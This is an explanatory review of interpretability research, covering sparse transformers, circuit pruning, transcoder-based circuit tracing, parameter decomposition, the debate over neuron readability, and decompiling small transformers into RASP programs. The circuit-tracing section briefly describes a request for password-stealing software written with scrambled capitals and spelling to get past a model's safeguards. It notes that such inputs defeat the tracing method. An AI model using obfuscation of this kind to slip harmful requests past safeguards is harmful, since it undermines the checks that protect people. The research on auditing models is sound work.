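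Circuits in ordinary models tend to be large and tangled. In the OpenAI paper *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to train models that would be easier to prune. They trained transformers on Python code in the usual way, except that after every training step they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. All weights could be nonzero at first, and the number allowed fell gradually, typically over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons.

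They wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model must choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. They then pruned the model separately for each task, using trained gates and mean ablation. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit left after pruning for this task has 12 nodes and 9 connections. A node is a neuron, an attention channel, or a point at which a component reads from or writes to the residual stream.

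The model chooses the closing quote for a string in two steps. In the first layer, one neuron detects quotes by being positive on either kind of opening quote, and a second records the type by being positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. Much later in the network, an attention head brings this information to the end of the string. In attention, each token has a key, which helps determine how much later tokens read from it, and a value, which is what they read. This head uses the quote detector as its key and the quote type as its value. The last token therefore reads mainly from the opening quote and receives a number that is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one, which determines the closing quote.

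The last token's query, which is its contribution to the attention score, appeared to be constant. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at one value across all the training data. This raised the loss less than a fifth as much as setting the query to zero did.

A second circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens and checking whether the average is high. If the model works this way, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close only one bracket. The model made this mistake even before any pruning, and ordinary dense models of similar ability made it too.

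At equal loss on the training data, circuits from the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those from dense models. The size of this advantage may depend on the method used to find circuits. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* reports that about 100 neurons are enough to control whether an ordinary language model makes verbs agree with their subjects.

Making a model sparser while keeping its total number of weights fixed makes it worse at predicting code. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights is more capable and easier to interpret, but Gao and colleagues could not keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in late 2026. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, for both training and use. This is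 partly because of hardware, since an Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers but only about 60 trillion on anything irregular.

### Circuits that the model doesn't use

A small, readable circuit may perform a task differently from the full model. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme repeated the OpenAI experiments on models trained on simple stories. Sparse models usually had smaller circuits, but the pruning method also found a circuit for a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. About 30 nodes gave more than 95% accuracy, compared with around 10 nodes for choosing between "he" and "she" at a similar loss. The model had presumably never learned the nonsense task, so the pruning must have assembled the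 circuit from parts that do other things.

Another experiment used sentences with two names, where the right pronoun refers to the first. The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. The full model had learned to match the first name, since it gave the right pronoun 81% probability on average even when both names had the same gender. The researcher ran the pruning 100 times with different random starting points, and many of the resulting circuits got the same-gender sentences almost completely wrong.

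Layer normalisation is part of the explanation. Pruning removes most of what the components add to the residual stream, which makes the numbers in the final list smaller. Normalisation then scales them back up, as in the example with (1, −1). A few nodes that have little influence in the full model can therefore determine the output of the pruned one. When the researcher held σ at its full-model values, the circuits became much larger.

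These experiments used zero ablation, which gave smaller circuits than OpenAI's mean ablation, though the researcher concedes that mean ablation might have given more faithful ones. The researcher attributes the problem to the pruning method and leaves open whether sparse training is worthwhile. Some common checks would not have caught the problem. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for instance, compares each circuit with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but a circuit for the nonsense task would very likely beat random sets, because the pruning selected it for its score. Gao and colleagues did check that deleting their circuits from the full model badly damages its performance. They acknowledge that their circuits fail stricter tests, including one that replaces the supposedly irrelevant activations with resampled values instead of averages.

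In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) delete one weight at a time instead of pruning the model for a task. They find the places in a text where the predictions change, then have a language model write a rule for when that weight matters. The rule passes if restoring the weight only where the rule applies undoes at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it only everywhere else undoes at most 25%. On text the rule-writing model had not seen, rules passed reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in OpenAI's sparse model and 10% in another sparse model, but for only 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense models. This is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights more meaningful, though most of the nonzero weights still have no short description of this kind.

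### Which network will people use?

An auditor needs to know about the network that the developer deploys. When the simplification is removing layer normalisation, the developer could deploy the simplified version. The loss in performance is small, and Kanavalau and colleagues found that their models generated text up to 1.18 times faster once they merged the constants into the weights. The developer would need to repeat any safety tests done on the original, given what happened to GPT-2 XL on The Pile.

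A simplified copy can mislead if the developer keeps the original model. GPT-2 Medium has a few neurons that regulate the confidence of its predictions through the final normalisation. Baroni and colleagues found that ablating these neurons raises the loss in the original but has no effect in the copy, so someone who studied only the copy would conclude that the neurons do nothing. Baroni and colleagues therefore advise caution in using the copies as stand-ins.

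Simplifying attention may also reduce performance so little that the simplified model could be deployed. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trained existing models further with a penalty on every link through which one token reads from another, while holding the loss near its original value. A model with 7 billion weights kept 0.44% of these links, and its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29. Circuits for specific tasks had up to 100 times fewer connections. The feed-forward blocks remain as dense as before, so the method simplifies only part of the model.

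Nobody is likely to deploy a weight-sparse model that takes 100 times as much compute to run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect such models to ever be as efficient as dense ones. They want to use sparse models to explain dense ones, so they built "bridges" between the two. Each bridge is a pair of simple trained functions that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. One bridge sits before each attention module and each feed-forward block. The researchers train the sparse model and the bridges together so that a computation can start in one model, cross a bridge, and finish in the other with nearly the same output as the dense model alone.

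In one test, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quote. They set the sparse model's quote-type channel to its value for a single quote, and used the bridge to translate this change into the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The tests show that a channel in the sparse model can correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the dense model goes through the same steps. The researchers call the results preliminary.

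There is less reason to expect the circuits of dense and sparse models to match when no bridge connects the models. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of one transformer on small logic proofs and compared their circuits. The two versions seemed to use many of the same attention heads, but much of this overlap disappeared when they broke ties between equally scored heads at random. The overlap in groups of connections was low, and sometimes close to chance.

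Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training a bridged sparse model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusal. The developer would have to choose those inputs in advance, and the sparse model's match to the original model would be untested on all other inputs.

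## Can the parts be replaced with readable ones?

Gao and colleagues obtained readable parts by training a new model with most of its weights at zero. Another approach keeps an existing model and replaces its least readable parts with substitutes that people can label. Researchers must choose what the substitutes consist of and how closely they must match the original. For several years, most of the field considered single neurons too hard to interpret to serve as the unit of analysis, so researchers trained additional networks to find better units. In autumn 2026, several researchers argued that most neurons had been readable all along.

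### Why researchers looked past neurons

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several things that seem unrelated. In the best-known case, one neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models looked harder to interpret in two results from 2023, which Cammarata recalls in the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. In a small one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

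The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. It could do this by giving each concept a direction, a particular combination of values across many neurons, instead of a neuron of its own. For example, a list of only two numbers can hold three concepts:

A = (1, 0)
B = (−0.5, 0.87)
C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check whether a concept is present, we multiply the list by the concept's direction, entry by entry, add the results, and treat a negative total as zero. If only A is present, the list is (1, 0). The total is 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, so B and C count as zero. If A and B are both present, the list is (0.5, 0.87), and the check gives 0.5 for each of them instead of 1. If all three are present, they cancel out and the check gives 0 for each. The scheme therefore works as long as the concepts rarely occur together. A list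 with thousands of numbers has room for many more directions that barely interfere with each other. But someone who looked at the numbers one at a time would find them polysemantic, since the first number here changes for all three concepts.

Superposition is only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out. Suppose the same list holds two concepts, with the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both numbers respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition, because the directions are at right angles and the concepts don't interfere with each other. AlexNet, another early image network, may be partly like this. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compared its neurons with its principal components, the perpendicular directions along which its activations vary most, and found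 that the components gave more complete and understandable explanations.

In either case, researchers have to find the right directions before they can read anything. They usually do this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a much longer list of "features", only a few of which are active at once. Transcoders, like the one Olah trained, have the same kind of features but, unlike autoencoders, can replace a block.

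### Circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used transcoders to build replacement models for two of Anthropic's language models, a small one with 18 layers and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their cross-layer transcoder has a set of features for each layer. A feature reads the residual stream at its own layer and can contribute to the output of that layer's feed-forward block and all later ones. If x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a_ℓ and the predicted block output ŷ_ℓ are

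a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)
ŷ_ℓ = D_1→ℓ · a_1 + D_2→ℓ · a_2 + … + D_ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

where the E's and D's are matrices of trained weights. JumpReLU outputs zero below a threshold and leaves larger numbers unchanged. Training minimises the squared difference between ŷ_ℓ and the block's real output y_ℓ, summed over layers, plus a penalty on active features. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token. The largest one for Haiku had 30 million, with 235 active.

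The next step is to replace every feed-forward block with the transcoder and run the model. The largest replacement for the 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues made the test fairly hard by using only prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence, so the match rate on ordinary text would probably be higher. Still, small errors accumulate because each layer's input contains the errors of earlier layers.

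To study one prompt, they therefore build a "local" replacement model. They run the original on the prompt and record how far the transcoder misses at each layer and token:

e_ℓ = y_ℓ − ŷ_ℓ

They add these error terms back as constants. They also freeze the attention patterns (how much each token reads from each other token) and the layer normalisation denominators at their original values. The local replacement model then produces exactly the same output as the original model on that prompt.

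Freezing also makes the direct effect of one feature on another linear. The effect equals the first feature's activation times a fixed weight, and each feature's total input is the sum of such effects. Ameisen and colleagues draw these effects as an attribution graph, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the possible output tokens. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. They prune the nodes that influence the output least, which typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces by 20% the share of behaviour explained. They then label features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar features by hand.

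The graph for "36+59=" in Haiku has separate paths for the rough size of the answer and for its last digit. On the last-digit path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 lead to a feature for that pair, which promotes answers ending in 5. The size path contributes a feature for sums near 92, and together the paths give 95. To test this, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for the final 6 in the original model, which then confidently answered 98. The tens digit was still right, which supports the idea of separate paths, and 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9. But reversing the features for the final 9 gave 91, not the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. The graph was better at predicting which part of the answer would change than what it would change to.

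### What the error terms leave out

The local replacement model's exact match with the original is not evidence that its features are good, because the error terms make up for whatever the transcoder gets wrong. If a block outputs 10 and the transcoder predicts 7, an error term of 3 makes the total right, and if the transcoder predicts 0, an error term of 10 does the same. Even an untrained transcoder with no active features would match exactly, because the error terms would copy the original's block outputs. The match also holds for only one prompt, and getting the error terms for another requires running the original again.

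A more informative measure is how much of the output's explanation leads back to the prompt and how much stops at an error term. An error term in a graph influences other nodes but has no inputs, so a path traced back to it ends there. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, compared with 37% for the same prompt with separate transcoders for each layer.

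The method works much worse on some prompts. The researchers asked Haiku for password-stealing software, using scrambled capitals and spelling, and the model refused. Almost every node on the scrambled tokens was an error term, so they could not trace the source of the refusal. They note that the transcoder had probably been trained on little text like this. Attempts to get around a model's safeguards often look unusual, so the method may be weakest on some of the prompts auditors care about most.

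Freezing the attention patterns leaves a different kind of gap. Haiku was asked to pick the year the Second World War ended and chose option B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(B)" when B is correct. It did not show how the model determined that B was correct, because that step happened in the attention patterns, which set the tokens the model reads from and are held fixed in the graph.

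Apart from these gaps, the replacement model's steps may still differ from the original's, as in the toy cases Olah describes. Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the local replacement model and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the differences grew considerably over further layers. The design of the cross-layer transcoder makes some divergence likely. When the original model matches Copenhagen with Denmark, features for the two places may reinforce each other over several layers. The transcoder can replace this chain with a few early features that write directly to many later layers, which makes the graph easier to read but leaves the chain out.

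Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team used to focus mainly on decomposing models completely, but now prioritises work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gives is the growing need to investigate real cases of misbehaviour, so the change does not show that decomposition can't work.

### Splitting the weights themselves

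Parameter decomposition does not train a substitute for a block. It splits the block's own weights into pieces, as Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, explain. In the current versions, each weight matrix W is a sum

W = U1·V1ᵀ + U2·V2ᵀ + … + Un·Vnᵀ

Each piece reads one direction, V, and writes one direction, U. For an input x, it contributes V·x times U. Together, the pieces give exactly the same output as the original matrix on every input, so no error terms are needed.

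This exactness is also guaranteed in advance. A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, just as 5 equals 2 + 3 but also 7 − 2, and most of these splits are meaningless. The method therefore adds three more requirements: removing any combination of the inactive pieces must leave the output unchanged, each piece should be computationally simple, and each input should activate as few pieces as possible.

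During training, an auxiliary network estimates which pieces matter for each input. The training procedure leaves those on and turns the others down by any amount from 0 to 100%. It penalises any change in the model's output, as well as the number of pieces that matter. The inactive pieces must be removable in any combination because their effects could otherwise cancel out. For example, if two supposedly inactive pieces contribute +4 and −4, removing both changes nothing, but removing only one changes the output and shows that the original model relied on them cancelling. Newer versions of the method search for the combination of removals that changes the output most, and train against it.

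Vigouroux and Sharkey trace the method through four versions. Attribution-based parameter decomposition (2025) split a network's weights into larger pieces, each meant to have one function. The stochastic version, also from 2025, introduced simple pieces that each read one direction and write one direction, and it removed random combinations of them. Together, these changes made harder toy problems manageable. VPD (2026) added the simplicity requirement and the search for the most damaging removals. It was the first version to decompose an entire transformer language model, which had four layers and 28 million weights, not counting those that represent tokens.

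Targeted parameter decomposition splits a network's weights into named pieces that explain only the inputs a researcher chooses. The rest of each weight matrix goes into a leftover piece, equal to the original weights minus the named pieces. On the chosen inputs, training removes some or all of the leftover piece in whatever way does the most harm, so the named pieces have to reproduce the output without it. On all other inputs, training leaves it in place. Without training on those other inputs, the named pieces would fit the chosen examples, but removing them would cause unpredictable changes elsewhere.

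In a toy network with 100 input features, ordinary decomposition found 100 mechanisms in the first matrix, one per feature. Targeting three of the features recovered exactly the three matching mechanisms, in about 500 training steps instead of 2,500. On the four-layer language model, Vigouroux and Sharkey targeted two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which programmers nearly always complete with "np" and "pd", and found 77 pieces. When they decomposed the model for each line separately, they found close matches for 69 of the 77, including 32 that the model seemed to use for both lines. Two targeted runs from different random starting points agreed well. Runs of the full decomposition of the same model agreed less well, with an average similarity of only about 0.5 between their best-matching pieces, where 1 would be identical.

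The complete set of pieces reproduces the original model exactly, but the smaller set used for explanation is only a rough match, as larger targets show. To extract everything the model uses for CSS, the language for styling web pages, the method needed 1,638 pieces and about 7% of the computation of the full decomposition. A model with only these pieces failed on other languages, as intended. On CSS, its predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of about 0.6. Assuming the usual units (nats), it gave the tokens the original expected about 45% less probability on (geometric) average.

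A test on a 12-layer model is better evidence of mechanistic faithfulness. Vigouroux and Sharkey swapped the directions written to by the pieces specific to each Python line, and left the directions those pieces read unchanged. As predicted, the model then completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and behaved almost the same on other text. Training had not optimised for this. However, they chose an easy case, and they warn that a network may have several redundant mechanisms for one task, some of which the decomposition could miss. Even this larger model is only about the size of GPT-2 Small.

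### The case for returning to neurons

Part of the case against neurons may have come from measuring them in the wrong place. The neurons in a feed-forward block produce activations, which a matrix then mixes into the list of numbers that the block adds to the residual stream. Earlier comparisons treated the entries of this mixed list as the neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* used the activations before mixing, which made circuits for subject-verb agreement in Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B about 100 times smaller. With a better way of ranking neurons, a circuit of about 200 neurons was enough. Setting all other neurons to their averages hardly changed the model's preference for the right verb form, while setting only these 200 to their averages nearly removed it. Circuits made of autoencoder features were no sparser, and they came with error terms.

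This result is about one kind of grammar, but Cammarata, who helped establish the idea that neurons are tangled and now works at the AI company Goodfire, makes a much broader claim. Cammarata and Olah found the circuit that introduced superposition in InceptionV1, in which a car feature appeared to spread into unrelated dog neurons. If the network were storing the car feature there, later neurons would have to read it back out, and Cammarata now finds that none do. Cammarata's essay attributes the incoherent neurons in the network's last layers mainly to architectural problems and weak tools. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99–100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret.

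Cammarata gives preliminary estimates for the open language model Qwen3-32B. About 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative activations, counted separately) had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were still unexplained. Cammarata argues that many jobs that seem unrelated grew out of one original job. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

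A Newsroom America article about the essay (2026) reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both have. It also reports two objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, which works on mathematical approaches to AI safety, writes that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of leading models. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% could both be roughly right, since someone could know what each neuron responds to without knowing how millions of them combine to produce a decision.

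Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) answer part of Potts's objection with measurements in Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. They studied another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they examined, and a second model used the descriptions to predict when the neurons would fire. The second model was right 95% of the time when it had to distinguish text that made a neuron fire from random text. This is a lenient test, because the description "mentions Colorado" would be enough to separate texts about Colorado from random ones even if it was wrong about where in those texts the neuron fires.

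In a harder test, the second model estimated a neuron's activation token by token. Tigges and colleagues then deleted the neuron and put these estimates in its place. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. They argue that strong activations account for most of a neuron's influence, but concede that some neurons really are polysemantic.

### What counts as one job

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic's fellowship programme, examines what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires both on text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel, so it is polysemantic if judged by its inputs. But it adds "John" in both cases, which suggests a single function when judged by its output. In the cases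 Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

Shone and Dunlap read a neuron's output with the J-lens, a tool that translates activity in the middle of a model into the words it makes more likely. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that the lens averages derivatives over many token positions, some of which are noisy enough to corrupt the average. The 1% figure therefore depends partly on how well the lens works. Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. Getting a model to misstate a fact usually takes changes to many neurons, they found, though most of those neurons represent something related to the fact. In a second part, they use neurons to detect harmful text and to audit models.

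The two sides may partly be talking about different parts of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects superposition in the residual stream, where compression is more necessary, but not in the neurons, where packing concepts together would create too much interference. Linsefors also notes that VPD found fewer working pieces in the feed-forward blocks than there are neurons, the opposite of what we would expect if the blocks contained more mechanisms than neurons. However, VPD's published decomposition is of a very small model. If Linsefors is right, the neurons in the blocks could be readable while the information passed between blocks still needs untangling.

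The most detailed reply to Goodfire concerns how many neurons a reader would have to follow. Tigges and colleagues studied a mixture of experts, a model in which a router sends each token to only a few of many groups of neurons. They found that keeping only the strongest 7.8% of activations in the chosen groups raised the loss by just 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tests 23 open models with the same 2.9% limit on the increase in loss. It points out that the 7.8% figure left out a group of neurons that is always on, and that counting this group raises the share to about 18% under the same rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

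Across Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. All four families of dense models (those that don't use a mixture of experts) showed the same pattern, with the number of neurons increasing between 1.4-fold and about 20-fold.

These numbers measure sparsity and don't depend on how well the neurons can be labelled. They are also compatible with the 200 neurons for subject-verb agreement, because that test measured only one difference in the output and kept the remaining neurons at their averages. The replacement for Anthropic's 18-layer model used 88 transcoder features per token, far fewer than 286,000 neurons, but it gave the same next token as the original only half the time. Nobody has yet compared neurons and features on the same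 large model at the same loss over ordinary text.

It is also unclear how far any of this extends to the leading commercial models. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, welcomes Goodfire's results but notes that outsiders can't tell whether the techniques work on architectures that companies keep private. inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test Cammarata's 90% figure directly. The result will depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing for neurons like the one for "John", since Cammarata says both change the percentage.

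## Can a transformer be turned back into a program?

Labels for single neurons or features leave out how they combine to produce an answer. A program would show this, because it lists the steps in order and gives the inputs of each. Decompilation translates a network's weights into a program that a person can read. Researchers have decompiled ordinary transformers only when the models were small and trained on one simple task, such as sorting a list of numbers. Some of those models were reduced to three-line programs.

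### A language with a transformer's operations

Attention makes decision trees a poor target for transformers, so it is easier to use a language in which attention is a basic operation. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, introduced one called RASP (Restricted Access Sequence Processing). Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value for each position in the input, and there are three main operations:

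- An elementwise operation computes a new value at each position from the values already there, as a feed-forward block does.
- Select compares positions in pairs and marks which positions each one will read from.
- Aggregate averages a variable over the marked positions. Select and aggregate together correspond to an attention head.

For example, a short RASP program can compute the fraction of characters so far that are x. Given "xacx", an elementwise operation writes 1 for every x and 0 for everything else, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. For each position, the select operation then marks that position and all earlier ones. The aggregate operation averages the values at the marked positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. RASP has no loops that run for as long as the input requires, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

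*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) is a compiler that turns RASP programs into transformer weights. It converts each operation into an attention head or a feed-forward block, assigns these to layers in a workable order, and gives every variable its own place in the residual stream. In the main example, the compiled version of the program that computes the share of x's uses 14 numbers per token, of which twelve encode the input, one marks the x's and one holds the running share. Because we know which program a compiled model implements, such models are useful for testing interpretability tools, as in Miller and colleagues' comparison of ablation methods.

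Decompiling an ordinary trained model is harder, since training does not keep the variables separate. Training might not even produce anything like a short program. Weiss and colleagues trained a transformer that used the same attention patterns as one of their RASP programs and got 99.9% of test cases right, but they had explicitly rewarded it for matching those patterns during training.

### Translating the weights exactly

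*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for models trained in the standard way. The researchers used small models with GPT-2's design, with one, two or four layers and up to four attention heads per layer. The method first translates a model into D-RASP, a dialect of RASP. D-RASP weights positions with softmax, as transformers do, while RASP only marks them as selected or not.

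The translation starts with two variables, "token" for the character at a position and "pos" for the position's number. Each is a list of zeros with a single 1. The model's initial list of numbers at a position is E·token + P·pos, where E and P are weight matrices. An attention head uses two more matrices, Q and K, to compute how strongly position i reads from position j. If we substitute the sum for both positions and multiply out, the score splits into four terms:

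score(i, j) = token_iᵀ·A1·token_j + token_iᵀ·A2·pos_j + pos_iᵀ·A3·token_j + pos_iᵀ·A4·pos_j

Here A1 = Eᵀ·Qᵀ·K·E, and the other A's are similar. The score is the same as before, but A1 is now a table with one row and one column for each character. An entry might give how strongly a "b" reads from an earlier "a". A person can interpret this table much more easily than Q and K, whose rows and columns have no obvious meaning.

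Each head then averages token and pos over the positions it reads from, which creates two new variables for later layers. The feed-forward block becomes an elementwise function of all the variables so far. Repeating this for every layer gives a program with the same output as the model.

The translation is exact only if every layer normalisation divides by a constant, so Huang and colleagues replace each divisor with a fitted constant. Unlike Baroni and colleagues, they do not retrain the other weights to compensate, because they want the program to describe the original model. If no constants preserve the model's behaviour well enough, decompilation fails.

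Exact programs grow very quickly with depth. With four heads per layer, each variable produces four more. Huang and colleagues also count a separate feed-forward function for each variable, which doubles the total, so the number of variables grows tenfold per layer, from 2 to 20, 200, 2,000 and 20,000. Each head in the fourth layer compares 2,000 variables with one another, which takes 4 million lines. By this count, the translation has 56 lines for a one-layer model and 16,201,616 for a four-layer one.

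Both figures come from a formula, because nobody wrote out the longer program. Splitting the feed-forward functions is also an approximation. Without the split, the same formula gives 38 and 331,700 lines.

### From 16 million lines to three

To avoid handling millions of lines, Huang and colleagues prune in stages. They first remove connections between whole components, then individual paths through the remaining components, and finally single terms in the attention scores. They use trainable gates to choose what to remove, as in some of the circuit searches described earlier. A closed gate usually replaces what it removes with a constant, which is trained to do as little damage as possible.

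They then try to replace each remaining table or function with a named primitive from a small library. One primitive is a table that matches identical characters, another selects the previous position, and a third keeps only the largest entry in a list. If no primitive fits a table, they push its entries towards zero or whole numbers to make it easier to inspect.

A decompilation counts as successful if the program matches the model on at least 90% of random inputs of up to 150 tokens. An input counts as a match only if the two agree at every position where the model was trained to give an answer.

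In one task, the model reads a string of letters and outputs the most frequent one. The one-layer and four-layer models whose translations had 56 and 16,201,616 lines both reduced to the same three-line program, which in plain words is:

```
share  = average of token over all positions so far
score  = 10,000 × share for letters, 0 for special markers
answer = softmax(score)
```

Suppose the string is "banana". The model receives the string with a marker at each end, so there are eight positions. At the last position, the share is 3/8 for "a", 2/8 for "n", and 1/8 for "b" and for each marker. The scores are therefore 3,750 for "a", 2,500 for "n", 1,250 for "b" and 0 for the markers. Because "a" leads by 1,250, softmax gives it practically all of the probability. The special rule for markers matters for one-letter strings, where the letter and the two markers would otherwise tie.

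The program matched the one-layer model on 99% of test strings and the four-layer model on 100%, to the nearest percent. It gave the right answer on about 100% of strings, so at least some of its disagreements with the one-layer model were probably the model's mistakes. A tidy program leaves out such mistakes, but an auditor may be looking for them. The match rate compares only the most likely token, so it doesn't measure whether the program and the model are equally confident. The factor of 10,000 in the primitive could make the program much more confident than the model.

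### Copying, brackets and sorting

Another program copies a list that has no repeated tokens, such as 14, 23, 6, 9. Its first select and aggregate operations store the previous token at each position. The second pair finds the position whose stored token matches the current one and reads the token there. For example, after writing 23, the model finds the position of 6, where 23 is stored, and writes 6. Researchers had already found this mechanism, called an induction head, in language models. The method produced it automatically, using only named primitives.

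A third program handles brackets nested at most four deep. At each step the model must list the symbols that could come next, so it needs to know how many brackets are still open. Averaging gives only each symbol's share of the string, but the start marker occurs exactly once, so its share can serve as a unit for counting. After "(()", the shares are 1/4 for the start marker, 2/4 for opening brackets and 1/4 for closing ones. Opening brackets lead by 1/4, or one unit, so one bracket is still open. The model allows another opening bracket if the lead is below four units, a closing bracket if it is above zero, and the end of the string if it is exactly zero.

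Huang and colleagues worked out that rule by looking at an unnamed function's outputs on sample inputs. The extracted code shows only that the function is applied to the shares. The sorting program also contains a function that they had to interpret by hand. Across all the published programs, named primitives replaced 34% of the select operations, 30% of the tables that produce output scores, and 19% of the elementwise functions. Many of these programs are therefore only partly readable, although the parts that need interpreting are much smaller than the original model.

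The method can also detect differences in mechanism that do not show in the output. Huang and colleagues decompiled one model at two points in its training, both after it had learned to copy strings in which no pair of neighbouring symbols occurs twice. The earlier version compared two symbols separately and added the results, while the later version used a feed-forward block to combine three symbols into a single variable. Both versions copied longer strings correctly almost every time.

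### Which models could be decompiled?

Huang and colleagues trained all the models on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on inputs of up to 150. On eight of the 11 algorithmic tasks, they found a model that generalised to the longer inputs, and they could decompile it. On the other three (copying strings with repeats, adding binary numbers, and telling whether a string has an even number of ones), no model generalised, and decompilation failed.

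They also used 17 formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by a rule, such as the bracket rule above. Models generalised on 14 of these languages, and could be decompiled for nine of those 14. On the three languages where models did not generalise, they could not be decompiled either.

To check how much depends on luck in training, Huang and colleagues trained ten models with different random starting points for each of the eight successful algorithmic tasks:

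| Task | Generalised (of 10) | Decompiled (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Most frequent letter | 10 | 10 |
| Most frequent bit | 10 | 10 |
| Sorting | 10 | 10 |
| Copying, no repeated symbols | 7 | 7 |
| Copying, no repeated pairs | 10 | 7 |
| Copying backwards | 8 | 9 |
| Counting from one number to another | 1 | 1 |
| Most frequent bit in three interleaved strings | 0 | 2 |

The two columns nearly match, but three models generalised and could not be decompiled, and at least three were decompiled without generalising. The success criterion was also somewhat loose. Adding the named primitives lowered the match rate of two published programs to 80% and 86%, below the 90% threshold, although each of those tasks has another program that stays above it.

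### No program, or a missed program?

Huang and colleagues don't regard the failures on models that did not generalise as a defect of the method. Earlier theoretical work had suggested that transformers generalise to longer inputs when a short RASP program for the task exists. On this view, a model that fails on longer inputs probably relies on a tangle of rules of thumb and so contains no short program to extract.

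They tested this on six models that were almost perfect on inputs of up to 50 tokens and poor on inputs of more than 100. Three could be decompiled if the program only had to match the model on the shorter inputs. For the other three, the match rate was still close to zero once constants replaced the layer normalisation. These three seem to work in a complicated way even on inputs they get right.

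The results on formal languages are harder to explain this way. Five models scored 100% at every length tested but could not be decompiled, all because their layer normalisation could not be replaced with constants. One of them handled brackets nested up to three deep, while the models for depths two, four and 12 all count brackets. Depth three is unlikely to be the only one of these without a short program. The depth-three model may use the division in layer normalisation as part of its calculation, which the method cannot express.

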